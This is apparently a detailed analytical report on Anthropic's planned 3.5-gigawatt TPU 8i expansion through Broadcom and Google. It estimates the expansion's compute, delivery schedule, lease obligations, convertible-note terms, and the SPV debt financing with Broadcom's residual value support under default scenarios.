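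The power draw of TPU 8i is harder to estimate. Google promises "up to" twice Ironwood's performance per watt. The 8i's 4-bit peak is about 2.2 times Ironwood's 8-bit peak, so if Google compared those two numbers, the new chip draws 2.2 ÷ 2 = 1.1 times as much power, or about 1.2 kilowatts. If Google compared 8-bit peaks, the 8i would draw only about 0.6 kilowatts, which is implausible because Tan told investors that power per chip rises with each generation. The real gain may also be smaller than the "up to" figure. At 1.5 times Ironwood's performance per watt, the chip would draw about 1.6 kilowatts.

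The companies did not say whether the 3.5 gigawatts cover whole sites, including cooling, or just the computers. The low case below assumes whole sites that need 1.2 watts in total for every watt of computing. The high case assumes that cooling comes on top of the 3.5 gigawatts.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with its share of rack and network | 1.6 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Factor for cooling and losses | 1.2 | 1.0 |
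| Power per installed chip | 1.92 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Chips in 3.5 gigawatts | 1.8 million | 2.9 million |
| Peak speed per chip | 5.05 petaflops (8-bit) | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) |
| Total operations per second | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²² |

The high case is 3.2 times the low one. The number format accounts for a factor of 2, the chip's power for 1.33 and cooling for 1.2. The biggest uncertainty is therefore how much of Anthropic's work can use 4-bit numbers, which can't be determined by measuring electricity. Ibarra and colleagues note that models served on Nvidia's chips lose some quality with 4-bit numbers compared with 8-bit ones.

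The million Ironwood chips in the October 2025 plan have a combined 8-bit peak of 4.6 × 10²¹ operations per second. The 3.5 gigawatts would provide 2.0 to 3.2 times that peak, using about 3.2 times the power. On these assumptions, TPU 8i is no better than Ironwood in peak 8-bit operations per watt, and its entire gain in peak efficiency comes from 4-bit arithmetic. This result depends on how we interpret Google's claim of "up to" twice the efficiency, so a published power figure could overturn it.

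Something similar probably happened one generation earlier. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* reports a sixfold gain in peak performance per watt from TPU v5p to Ironwood. But Google states Ironwood's peak speed in 8-bit floating point, which no earlier TPU supported natively, so part of that gain likely came from the shorter format.

Working systems also run well below peak speed. Patel and colleagues use 30 percent of peak as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs, and they estimate that Anthropic can reach 40 percent on TPUs because it employs former Google compiler experts and writes its own low-level code. At 40 percent, the low case yields 3.7 × 10²¹ useful operations per second. If the 128 inactive chips in each 8i pod are spares, the total is lower still, because about 11 percent of the installed chips are idle at any given moment.

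Ibarra and colleagues measured Ironwood running the open model Qwen3.5 397B with 8-bit numbers. When each user received a slow 20 tokens per second, an Ironwood chip processed 9,364 tokens per second, about 5 percent more than Nvidia's B200. At most other speeds the Nvidia chips processed more per chip, though Ironwood often cost less per token. An Ironwood is thus roughly comparable to a B200, which Nvidia began selling about a year earlier. No such measurements are public yet for TPU 8i. Tan, who sells TPU 8i, said it matches or surpasses Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin.

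### Who makes what

Google decides what the TPU should do and designs its architecture and software. Broadcom turns the design into a chip that a factory can make. On the September call, Tan said his company contributes the circuits that move data quickly between chips, the integration of high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging. Broadcom also supplies networking parts and, in Anthropic's case, complete racks.

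Google has a second design partner, MediaTek of Taiwan. According to Tan, MediaTek works on TPU 8t and Broadcom on TPU 8i. He added that Broadcom's chip shipped first even though work on MediaTek's began earlier. This split between the two companies also suggests that Anthropic's racks will hold the 8i, since Broadcom has little reason to supply its rival's chip.

Neither Google nor Broadcom owns a factory for advanced processors. SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* found in 2023 that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, had made all of Google's TPUs, with high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC very probably makes the 8i as well, because hardly any other company can produce such chips in volume.

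Packaging is the step that turns separate pieces of silicon into a working chip. In TSMC's usual method for AI chips, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon layer full of tiny wires. That layer rests on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the machine. A shortage of any of these parts limits how many chips can be finished, so a factory with too few memory stacks can't use its spare processors.

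Google also supplies the Axion, the ordinary processor that feeds data to the TPUs. ServeTheHome reports one Axion for every two TPU 8i chips.

### Broadcom's delivery schedule

Tan has given investors a growing schedule for Anthropic over three earnings calls in 2026.

| Call | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 gigawatt | | |
| June | more than 1 gigawatt | another 5 gigawatts, beginning in 2027 | |
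| September | 1 gigawatt of Ironwood | another 5 gigawatts, of TPU 8i | another 10 gigawatts |

In March, Tan said the 2026 deliveries were "off to a very good start", according to Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals*. By September, Broadcom was shipping Ironwood in high volume to both Anthropic and Google and planned to speed up Anthropic's deliveries the next quarter. The first production shipments of TPU 8i went to Google.

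The 2026 gigawatt may be separate from much of the October 2025 plan. Anthropic's $21 billion of rack orders from Broadcom would buy about 840,000 Ironwoods at $25,000 each. Those chips would draw about 0.9 gigawatts, nearly all of Tan's gigawatt. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic also rents 600,000 Ironwoods from Google Cloud, which would need about 0.65 gigawatts more. If both figures are right, Anthropic's TPU capacity for 2026 is closer to 1.5 gigawatts than to 1.

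The June wording, "beginning in 2027", allows deliveries to continue into later years, while Tan's September forecast puts all 5 gigawatts in 2027. Tan also said Broadcom had "clear line of sight" to another 10 gigawatts in 2028, which is weaker than a signed order, and confirmed to an analyst that all 10 were for Anthropic. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $200 billion to $300 billion, far more than the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic estimated in its prospectus for further TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031.

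Broadcom's revenue forecast doesn't fit the full schedule either. The company expects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the gigawatts Tan had listed for all customers and got roughly 10 for 2027 and 20 for 2028. The forecast revenue therefore works out to only $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Tan first treated this figure as proof that his chips are cheap, but later in the call he gave the range of $20 billion to $30 billion.

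At the higher prices, the forecast revenue of $345 billion would pay for about 12 to 17 of the 30 gigawatts that customers want. Tan said customers would take all 30 if their sites were ready, but that Broadcom conservatively expected somewhat less to enter service in the two years. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) quotes him as having "a pretty high degree of confidence" in shipping $350 billion of AI chips over that period.

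If every customer received the same share of what it wants, the $115 billion forecast for 2027 would mean about 1.9 to 2.9 gigawatts for Anthropic that year, instead of 5. Even the 3.5 gigawatts from April would not all arrive in 2027. Anthropic could receive more, because customers who buy chips without racks pay Broadcom less per gigawatt, which leaves room in the forecast for more deliveries. But the forecast also includes networking equipment for companies that don't buy Broadcom's AI chips, which leaves less of it for those chips. Broadcom's financial year ends around the start of November, so the forecast leaves out the last two months of 2027.

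### Could memory or packaging shortages delay it?

Tan said in September that Broadcom had secured the supply to meet its revenue forecasts for both years. A shortage is therefore more likely to keep Broadcom from exceeding those forecasts than to make it miss them. This is only partly reassuring for Anthropic, because the forecasts may not cover everything Anthropic expects to receive.

Memory looks like the most serious constraint. With eight stacks per chip, 3.5 gigawatts of TPU 8i would need about 15 to 23 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Tan said the 2028 forecast depends on supplies of this memory, advanced silicon wafers and substrates. AI servers also need ordinary system memory, which Broadcom doesn't necessarily provide, so its customers have to secure it themselves. CRN reports that the memory shortage can delay customers' use of Broadcom's chips, so finished TPUs could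 sit unused until the cheaper system memory arrives.

The evidence on packaging is mixed. Substrates have been enough of a bottleneck for Broadcom to build its own plant in Singapore, which will start supplying them in the 2027 financial year. The biggest deliveries are due that year, so the plant can help, but any trouble starting it up would come at a bad time. There is less evidence on the step in which TSMC joins processors and memory. When the Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis asked about substrates and alternatives to TSMC's method, Tan spoke only about substrates. He didn't name TSMC's packaging as a bottleneck during the call, but he also didn't say how much of it Broadcom had reserved.

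Lasers are also scarce. The optical links between racks depend on them, and an Ironwood rack has 1.5 optical connections for every chip. Tan said demand for lasers was quickly outgrowing the industry's supply. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said the company was more than tripling its laser capacity year on year. Broadcom makes its own lasers, so it can respond to this shortage more directly than to a shortage of memory.

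Tan was more worried about whether customers could start using the chips on time. He said that when the capacity becomes available depends on land, power and buildings, and that Broadcom checks its customers' sites before it counts on their orders. Broadcom plans to report its next results on 9 December 2026. It doesn't intend to update its AI revenue forecasts for 2027 and 2028 every quarter, so the first sign of a delay may come from its shipments to Anthropic.

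## What has Anthropic promised to pay, and can it back out?

Anthropic has promised to pay about $125.2 billion in rent for TPU racks over five years, an average of $25 billion a year. No known term of the lease lets it take fewer racks if its sales fall. It can postpone up to $42 billion of the payments by issuing notes to Broadcom, but interest on the notes adds to the total it owes.

### Who leases the racks, and when the rent starts

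Broadcom leases the racks to an Anthropic subsidiary, but it can transfer its side of such leases to investors. In its accounts for the quarter to 3 May, Broadcom (2026) reported that on 8 June 2026 it arranged for "an investor partner" to take over some contracts for AI racks and the leases under which a customer uses them. Broadcom named neither company in the note, but Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, identifies the customer as Anthropic and the partner as Apollo, a large American investment firm.

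In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a similar $63 billion transaction. In that deal, the lessor is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company formed to buy the racks. Anthropic will therefore probably pay rent to several lessors, although Broadcom supplies the hardware in each case.

The racks from the April deal start arriving in 2027, so the rent should start then. Under US accounting rules, a lease begins when the lessor makes the equipment available for use, and Broadcom wrote that its exposure under the June leases would grow as the racks "are deployed". Both suggest that the rent will increase as each rack is added. If the racks arrived at an even pace through 2027 and each stayed for five years, Anthropic would pay about $12.5 billion in 2027, $25 billion a year from 2028 to 2031, and $12.5 billion in 2032.

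However, "deployed" could mean that a rack has reached the site, passed Anthropic's tests, or started running. If rent starts on arrival, Anthropic pays for racks that are still waiting for electricity, whereas if it starts when the rack is running, the lessor bears the cost of the delay. The difference could matter a lot, because Hock Tan's main worry in September was that customers' sites wouldn't be ready. At the average rate, a three-month wait for all the racks would cost $6.3 billion in rent.

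Anthropic appears to have begun entering into leases for Anthropic Direct earlier than Forlini's date of around 30 September 2026. The note agreement, which exists only to cover fees under the lease, took effect on 31 March, and Broadcom was already passing leases on to an investor in June. KSL also had the $125.2 billion figure on 1 October, from a prospectus that Anthropic must have largely written before the end of September. Because 30 September ends a quarter, it is more likely the date up to which the prospectus counts commitments.

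### Does the $125.2 billion pay for the 3.5 gigawatts?

The $125.2 billion lease probably covers the 3.5-gigawatt expansion, but this is an inference. KSL mentions both the lease and the April announcement but doesn't say they are the same deal. The banks come closer in their press release, where they describe the $63 billion transaction as part of the capacity agreement that Broadcom had already announced, with deliveries from 2027, but they don't mention the $125.2 billion. That sum could also include the gigawatt of Ironwood chips that Broadcom is delivering in 2026, or all 5 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027.

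| Capacity the lease covers | Rent per gigawatt, five years | Rent per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 gigawatts (April deal only) | $35.8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 4.5 gigawatts (April deal and 2026 gigawatt) | $27.8 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 5 gigawatts (Tan's plan for 2027) | $25.0 billion | $5.0 billion |

The June leases help test these readings. Broadcom agreed to cover the customer's rent if the customer defaults, and put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. If these leases are for the $21 billion of racks that Anthropic had ordered for 2026, the rent is at least 1.4 times the hardware price (29 ÷ 21). At the same ratio, a lease of $125.2 billion implies a hardware price per gigawatt of at most $26 billion for 3.5 gigawatts, $20 billion for 4.5 gigawatts and $18 billion for 5 gigawatts. Tan has given a range of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, so 3.5 gigawatts fits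 best.

The draft prospectus that Parekh summarised in October supports the same conclusion. It put Anthropic's commitment for Broadcom TPUs at more than $160 billion, roughly $35 billion above the $125.2 billion lease. The difference could plausibly be rent for the 2026 gigawatt, since the lease works out to about $36 billion per gigawatt over 3.5 gigawatts.

Forlini reports that the $125.2 billion excludes interest. This may exclude only the interest on any notes that Anthropic issues to pay the rent, in which case $125.2 billion is the full rent. But lease accounting also counts part of each rent payment as interest. If Anthropic left that part out, it will actually pay more than $125.2 billion. At 9 percent a year, the rate on Broadcom's notes, 20 equal quarterly payments would total about $157 billion.

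That total is also close to the draft's $160 billion, and it would change the comparison with Tan's prices. The $125.2 billion would then be roughly the price of the hardware. That works out to $35.8 billion per gigawatt for 3.5 gigawatts, which is too high, but the sum is about right for 4.5 or 5 gigawatts. So either the sum is the full rent for the April capacity, or it excludes interest and covers more capacity. The first seems somewhat more likely, because Forlini describes the figure as rent payments. In both cases, Anthropic's total payments come to between $31 billion and $36 billion per gigawatt over five years.

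None of these amounts includes buildings or electricity. If the lease covers only the 3.5 gigawatts, and that capacity consists of 1.8 to 2.9 million chips, Anthropic will pay about $1.00 to $1.60 per chip for every hour of the lease, whether or not it uses the chip.

Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). At that rate, a full year would cost $17.8 billion, and the Broadcom rent alone would be 40 percent more than that.

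It also helps explain why press totals for Anthropic's commitments vary so much. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion probably leaves out the Broadcom lease and the SpaceX maximum, because adding both gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which matches the $800 billion that Downing reported three days later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion of compute commitments from the amended November filing. That is the figure to use, because it comes from the later filing.

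### Can Anthropic take less if its business weakens?

The lease terms make it more likely that Broadcom's April condition, "continued commercial success", is a warning about credit risk and not a right to scale back. Anthropic owes a fixed series of quarterly fees, and it would have little reason to warn investors that it might default on them if it could return the racks when sales were poor.

Broadcom also had good reason not to let Anthropic cancel easily. On 3 May 2026, Broadcom had $128.1 billion of unconditional purchase commitments, mostly for inventory, with $55.2 billion falling in its 2027 financial year and $72.9 billion in 2028. These commitments cover parts for all its customers, and Broadcom has to pay for them even if a customer cancels, so it might be left with the parts if Anthropic could cancel freely.

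The price per pod is blacked out in the contract, so readers can't work out how many racks the rent covers. Anthropic also withheld several of the prices at which the notes convert into shares. Rijo notes that every redaction cites the same securities rule, which lets a company omit information only if it is not material and the company treats it as private or confidential.

That rule makes a hidden right to cancel improbable. An option to cancel $125 billion of rent would be material to investors by almost any standard. It would also reassure them, so Anthropic would want to mention it. The redactions could still hide smaller forms of flexibility, such as a right to move a delivery date by a few months.

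Before any price was public, analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $42 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, that would buy only 1.4 to 2.1 gigawatts, so the analysts either assumed a lower price or didn't expect all 3.5 gigawatts to arrive that year.

### Paying rent with convertible notes

Under its March agreement with Broadcom, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with convertible notes, which can turn into Anthropic shares on set terms.

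The agreement rules out paying any part of a note in cash, so Anthropic can't use the notes to pay salaries or electricity bills, or to rent computing from another supplier. The notes save Anthropic only the cash it would otherwise have spent on rent.

A note carries 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the principal every quarter rather than paid in cash, so the next quarter's interest is calculated on a larger amount.

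An average quarter of rent is $125.2 billion ÷ 20 = $6.26 billion. Interest of 9 percent a year is 2.25 percent a quarter, so after the first quarter Anthropic owes $6.26 billion × 1.0225 = $6.40 billion. The table shows how the debt grows if Anthropic repays nothing and the note isn't converted.

| Time since the note was issued | At 9 percent | At 13 percent |
|---|---|---|
| At issue | $6.26 billion | $6.26 billion |
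| 1 year | $6.84 billion | $7.11 billion |
| 3 years | $8.18 billion | $9.19 billion |
| 5 years | $9.77 billion | $11.87 billion |

If Anthropic used notes for every payment from the first quarter on, it would reach the $42 billion limit in the seventh quarter, after about 20 months of rent, and would then have to pay in cash. If the notes were still outstanding at the end of the fifth year, Anthropic would owe about $60 billion on them, more than 40 percent above the rent they covered, which is a third of the lease.

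The debt can be converted into shares instead of being repaid in cash. The number of shares is the amount owed divided by the conversion price, so the blacked-out prices matter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimates a public offering price of $70 to $78 per share. At $74, notes of $42 billion would convert into roughly 568 million shares. That is equal to about 69 percent of the 825 million shares in the offering, but only about 2 percent of the company if it is worth $2 trillion, the valuation that KSL reports as possible. A conversion price below the market price would give the holder more shares, at the expense of the other stockholders.

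KSL reports that Broadcom can designate a financing partner to put up the money, so Broadcom may not hold the notes itself. It probably needs this option for the racks that SPVs own, because the SPVs have to repay their lenders in cash and can't easily accept Anthropic's notes as rent. Somebody would have to pay the SPV in cash and take the note in exchange. If nobody does, Anthropic can use the notes only for leases that Broadcom keeps, and the $42 billion would be worth less to Anthropic than it appears.

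The restricted cash deposit Anthropic made in April secures the notes, and Anthropic may have to add to it "in certain circumstances". KSL gives neither the amount nor the circumstances. The deposit partly defeats the purpose of the notes, since Anthropic can't spend that cash on anything else. If the additional payments depend on Anthropic's financial health, it would have to make them when it is short of money.

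Anthropic had probably not issued any notes by mid-November. It wrote in the prospectus that it didn't expect to sell any before completing its public offering, and the amendment of 17 November shows that the offering was still pending. It also had no rent to pay yet on racks that arrive in 2027. Anthropic plans to sell about 801 million shares itself, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees at the estimated price. With that much cash, it may have little reason to borrow at 9 percent unless it wants to save the money for other suppliers.

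### What a default would do

Anthropic's prospectus warns that certain defaults could make "a substantial portion" of the lease obligations due immediately, and would also limit Anthropic's ability to pay them with notes. These can be payment defaults, which are missed payments, or performance defaults, which are failures to do something else the contract requires.

The two terms together are harsher than either alone. Suppose Anthropic defaulted after paying one year of average rent, with $100 billion left to pay over four years. If half of that fell due at once, it would owe $50 billion, nearly three times the $17.0 billion in revenue that Rijo reports for the third quarter of 2026. The notes are meant to help when cash is tight, but they might not be available in the worst case.

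However, a breach doesn't always stop Anthropic from using the notes, since the contract sets a 13 percent rate for notes issued in a Breach Period. Most likely, a less serious breach raises the rate on new notes, and a serious one stops Anthropic from using them. As Rijo describes it, the higher rate applies only to notes issued during the breach, so older notes would stay at 9 percent.

Under the June leases, according to Broadcom's accounts, if the customer defaults, Broadcom can either take over the lease, paying the rent itself and finding another use for the racks, or arrange a sale of them. Either option would reduce Broadcom's loss, but it would help Anthropic only if the contract deducts the proceeds from Anthropic's debt. Anthropic would lose the computing capacity in any case.

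In theory, Anthropic could let the subsidiary that signed the lease fail without making the rest of the company liable. Lessors usually demand a guarantee from the parent company to prevent this. Even without a guarantee, Anthropic would lose the machines its customers depend on and would struggle to lease others.

If business did weaken, Anthropic would more likely try to renegotiate. It would have some leverage, because Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest XPU customer in both 2027 and 2028, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings* (2026). If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would have to cover losses on racks already delivered and find buyers for the rest, possibly while other AI companies were also cutting back. To avoid that, Broadcom might prefer to stretch out deliveries or accept more notes. But it would be negotiating as Anthropic's supplier, lessor and lender at once,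 which Anthropic lists in its prospectus as a potential conflict of interest. Broadcom could, for example, agree to later payments in return for higher prices on the next generation of chips.

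## Who puts up the money for the chips, and who loses if Anthropic defaults?

Outside investors put up almost all the money. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) borrows it, buys racks from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and the used racks sold for too little, lenders without Broadcom's protection would take the first large losses, and Broadcom would cover the shortfall for the others. Two such deals are public, one of about $35 billion in June 2026 and one of $63 billion in October.

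### How an SPV pays for the racks

1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease for racks that Broadcom has yet to deliver.
2. Banks, insurers and credit funds agree to lend to the SPV, because the lease promises it a known stream of rent.
3. As the racks arrive, the SPV draws on the loans and pays Broadcom. The SPV owns the racks, and the lenders can claim them as collateral.
4. Anthropic pays rent to the SPV.
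5. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans.

If an SPV borrows $1 billion at 6 percent a year and repays it in 20 equal quarterly payments, each payment is about $58 million. In the first payment, $15 million is interest and $43 million reduces the debt. Over five years Anthropic would pay about $1.16 billion for racks that cost $1 billion, plus whatever profit the SPV's owner adds.

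Anthropic gets the machines without raising tens of billions of dollars up front, and Broadcom gets its money on delivery instead of over five years. The lenders get a claim on specific machines and a lease, separate from Anthropic's other debts. According to Epoch AI, a separate company also lets Broadcom define exactly when its promise to the lenders begins and the most it can cost.

### The $35 billion transaction of June 2026

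On 9 June, Apollo (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform, a financing programme with Broadcom and Blackstone, another investment firm. The programme is meant to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028. At Hock Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $400 billion to $600 billion. The intended customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal.

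The programme's opening transaction, in June, appears to fund an earlier deployment than the one announced in April. Kirkland & Ellis describe it as paying for a "previously announced capacity expansion" of more than 1 gigawatt, with racks going into Fluidstack sites from mid-2026. Fluidstack leases data centers and runs them for Anthropic. The April capacity starts only in 2027, and Tan listed the 2026 gigawatt separately from the April agreement in Broadcom's June earnings call (transcribed in VectorShift, 2026). However, the June deal served as the model for financing the April capacity.

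The SPV's debt has three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes | to banks |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes | to institutional investors, including Apollo's insurer Athene |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no | at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar |

李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, which relies on the *Financial Times*, gives the details of the sale. It lists A1 at $600 million, evidently a mistake, since Epoch AI and Quartz (2026) both give $6 billion. 李 also reports that Atlas SP, an Apollo company, put in $800 million of equity and so became the SPV's owner. That equity is only 2.3 percent of the $35.3 billion in combined debt and equity.

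The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, averaging roughly $2.2 billion per stage. Epoch AI expects about $24 billion to be paid out by summer 2027, which leaves more than $10 billion for later. Some of the racks financed by these loans could therefore arrive at the same time as the first ones from the April deal. Releasing the money in stages keeps the amount at risk roughly in line with the number of racks the lenders could sell.

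Broadcom promised the A1 and A2 lenders "residual value support". If Anthropic persistently fails to pay its rent, the SPV can sell the racks, and if the sale doesn't raise enough to repay these lenders, Broadcom makes up the difference. Because of this promise, both classes of debt are rated in the middle of the investment-grade range. 李 points out that the rating in effect reflects Broadcom's credit, not Anthropic's.

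### What Broadcom's promise is worth

A2 pays 2.75 percentage points less than B, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats that gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2 lenders also get paid before B lenders and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone. But the support could be worth more than the gap, because B is a small class. If Anthropic had tried to borrow the whole $34.5 billion on its own credit, lenders might have asked for well over 8.5 percent, or declined.

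The lenders also wanted a higher rate on the protected debt than the arrangers seem to have expected. A week before the announcement, Semafor reported that the part backed by Broadcom would pay 4.75 to 5 percent and that the rest was under discussion at 8.75 to 9 percent. The A2 notes ended up at 5.75 percent. Even averaged with the lower-rate A1 notes, the senior rate would be above 5 percent unless Treasury yields were around 1 percent.

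The B notes sold at about the yield Semafor had reported. A buyer who pays 98 or 99 cents for a dollar of five-year debt at 8.5 percent earns roughly 8.75 to 9 percent a year. So in the June sale, the debt that relied on Broadcom was harder to sell than the debt that relied on Anthropic, at least relative to what people close to the sale expected. The B class was also less than a fifth of the size, which made it much easier to fill.

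### The $63 billion transaction of October 2026

This transaction finances the April agreement. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley linked the two in their release of 26 October. The borrower is a newly formed SPV, separate from the one that owns the June racks. Apollo, which led the June deal, is not among the four lead partners, although in August it was in talks to take part.

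Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien loans, whose lenders have first claim on the racks. Blackstone is the only provider of the committed portion of the second-lien loans, which are repaid after the first-lien loans. The first-lien loans total about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the debt, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story. That leaves about $19.5 billion in second-lien loans. Broadcom's residual value support covers only an amount equal to the first-lien loans.

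Lenders without Broadcom's support therefore take on far more of the risk than in June. They provide 31 percent of the debt instead of 13 percent, and more than four times as much money. This helps Broadcom because, if the October racks cost $63 billion and Anthropic defaulted before repaying anything, Broadcom would have to pay only if the racks lost more than 31 percent of their value. In the June deal, it would have to pay if they lost 15 percent.

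The $63 billion transaction probably doesn't pay for all of the April capacity. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, the full 3.5 gigawatts would cost $70 billion to $105 billion, so Broadcom may need to finance another $7 billion to $42 billion of racks.

Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, cites Bloomberg for August talks about a senior part of $60 billion to $70 billion and a junior part of roughly $30 billion. Both parts had shrunk by about a third by October. The reason is more likely a smaller order than lenders' doubts about Anthropic's credit, especially since the August talks also covered chips for other companies. If lenders had doubted Anthropic's credit in particular, the junior part should have shrunk more than the senior one.

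Anthropic's lease may well cover the 2026 racks as well as the new ones, because the $125.2 billion it owes in rent is fairly close to the amount needed to repay both financings. Repaying $63 billion over five years at, say, 7 percent takes about $75 billion, and repaying the $35.3 billion from June at 6 percent takes about $41 billion, for a total of $116 billion. The earlier comparison between Broadcom's $29 billion backstop and $21 billion of rack orders suggested that the lease covers the 3.5 gigawatts alone. That evidence is weaker than it looked, because the June SPV borrowed $34.5 billion and so is presumably buying more than $21 billion of racks.

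### How much of the October debt has found buyers?

Banks that arrange a loan this large normally sell most of it on. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley began offering pieces of the senior loan to other banks on about 5 October, three weeks before the public announcement, according to Wallstreetcn's *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销* (2026). The senior loan was then about $42 billion. Broadcom, which has an A- rating, supports the loan, so the banks could later move it into private placements or the investment-grade bond market.

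The junior debt is harder to sell because its buyers depend on Anthropic's rent and the racks for repayment. Wallstreetcn put it at $18 billion at the time and said Blackstone had committed to take about $9 billion and would help sell the rest. The banks were considering waiting until after Anthropic's public offering, when buyers could study its accounts. That offering was still pending in mid-November, so the junior debt may well not have gone on sale by then.

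If Blackstone's share is still about $9 billion, roughly $10.5 billion of the junior debt had no committed lender when the banks announced the deal. This fits the banks' phrase "the committed portion of the second lien financing". In that case, the SPV can count on about $52 billion of the $63 billion transaction.

Neither the release nor KSL's report gives an interest rate. If the senior debt sells at close to Broadcom's own borrowing costs, lenders still trust Broadcom's promise after two large deals in five months. A junior rate much higher than the 8.5 percent on the June B notes would mean that lenders want a higher return to take on Anthropic's risk at four times the size, even after seeing its prospectus.

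Wallstreetcn reports that rent on the October racks begins only after delivery, though it is unclear whether delivery means when the racks arrive at the site or when they start running.

### Working through a default

Suppose Anthropic stops paying after the June SPV has bought all its racks for $35.3 billion and repaid a fifth of each class of debt. The SPV still owes $4.8 billion on A1, $19.2 billion on A2 and $3.6 billion on B. Suppose the racks then sell for $14 billion, about 40 percent of what they cost. All of these figures are assumptions except the original size of the deal.

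The $14 billion from the sale goes to the A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $24 billion. Broadcom pays the remaining $10 billion, so they lose nothing. No sale money is left for the B lenders, who lose all $3.6 billion they lent, and Atlas SP loses its $800 million. The table also covers a higher and a lower resale price.

| Racks sell for | Share of cost | A1 lenders lose | A2 lenders lose | Broadcom loses | B lenders lose | Atlas SP loses |
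|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | 74% | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $14 billion | 40% | 0 | 0 | $10 billion | $3.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $7 billion | 20% | 0 | 0 | $17 billion | $3.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

On these balances, Broadcom pays nothing as long as the racks sell for at least $24 billion, or 68 percent of their cost. If they sell for less, Broadcom pays the difference. The A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if Broadcom also can't pay. In the middle row, they would then lose $10 billion between them, with A1 losing $2 billion and A2 losing $8 billion if the two rank equally.

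The example leaves out the cost of the sale, any interest that builds up before it, and what the SPV could recover from Anthropic, which would still owe the rent. A company that pays out on a guarantee usually takes over the creditor's claim, so Broadcom might get some of its $10 billion back years later.

Broadcom could also take over the lease instead of having the racks sold. At an average interest rate of 6 percent, about $31 billion of rent would remain in this example. Taking over the lease would cost Broadcom less than the $10 billion in the middle row if a new customer paid more than about two-thirds of the old rent. The B lenders would much prefer this, since the full rent would presumably repay them too, even though Broadcom promised them nothing.

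### Why nobody knows what a used TPU is worth

Google kept its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers for most of their history, so few have ever been sold and there is no record of resale prices.

There are also few possible buyers. A TPU rack works best as part of a pod, with Google's optical switches and software, in a building with liquid cooling and enough power. A buyer also needs engineers who can write code for TPUs, or Google's help. Google is the obvious buyer, and it would know that the seller had few others. Putting more than 900,000 chips (about a gigawatt of Ironwoods) on the market at once would also push the price down.

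New TPU generations lower the value of old ones. If TPU 8i delivers the full 80 percent more inference per dollar that Google advertises, a used Ironwood must sell for no more than 56 percent of its original price (1 ÷ 1.8) to match the value of a new 8i. At that price, the $35.3 billion of June racks would sell for less than $20 billion, and Broadcom would owe more than $4 billion in the example above. The racks for the April deal will also lose value when the next TPU arrives, and Google has been releasing a new generation about every year.

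How much Broadcom would lose in a default depends on why Anthropic failed. If demand for AI had collapsed, other AI companies would be cutting back too, and the racks would sell for the least just when Broadcom had to cover the difference. If Anthropic had failed for reasons of its own, such as losing customers to OpenAI, Broadcom would lose much less, because the company that won those customers would need more chips. AI chips were scarce in 2026, and in such a market someone would probably pay well for racks already installed and running, but Anthropic is unlikely to default under those conditions.

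### How much Broadcom could lose

Broadcom reported a maximum exposure of $29 billion for the June deal, slightly less than the $30 billion of debt it supports. The exposure rises as racks arrive and falls as Anthropic pays, so the full amount is never at risk at once. The October deal could add up to about $43.5 billion. The two maximums total $72.5 billion, more than the $66.7 billion that Broadcom itself owed in May. Anthropic can also pay rent with $42 billion of notes, which would increase the exposure further if Broadcom kept them.

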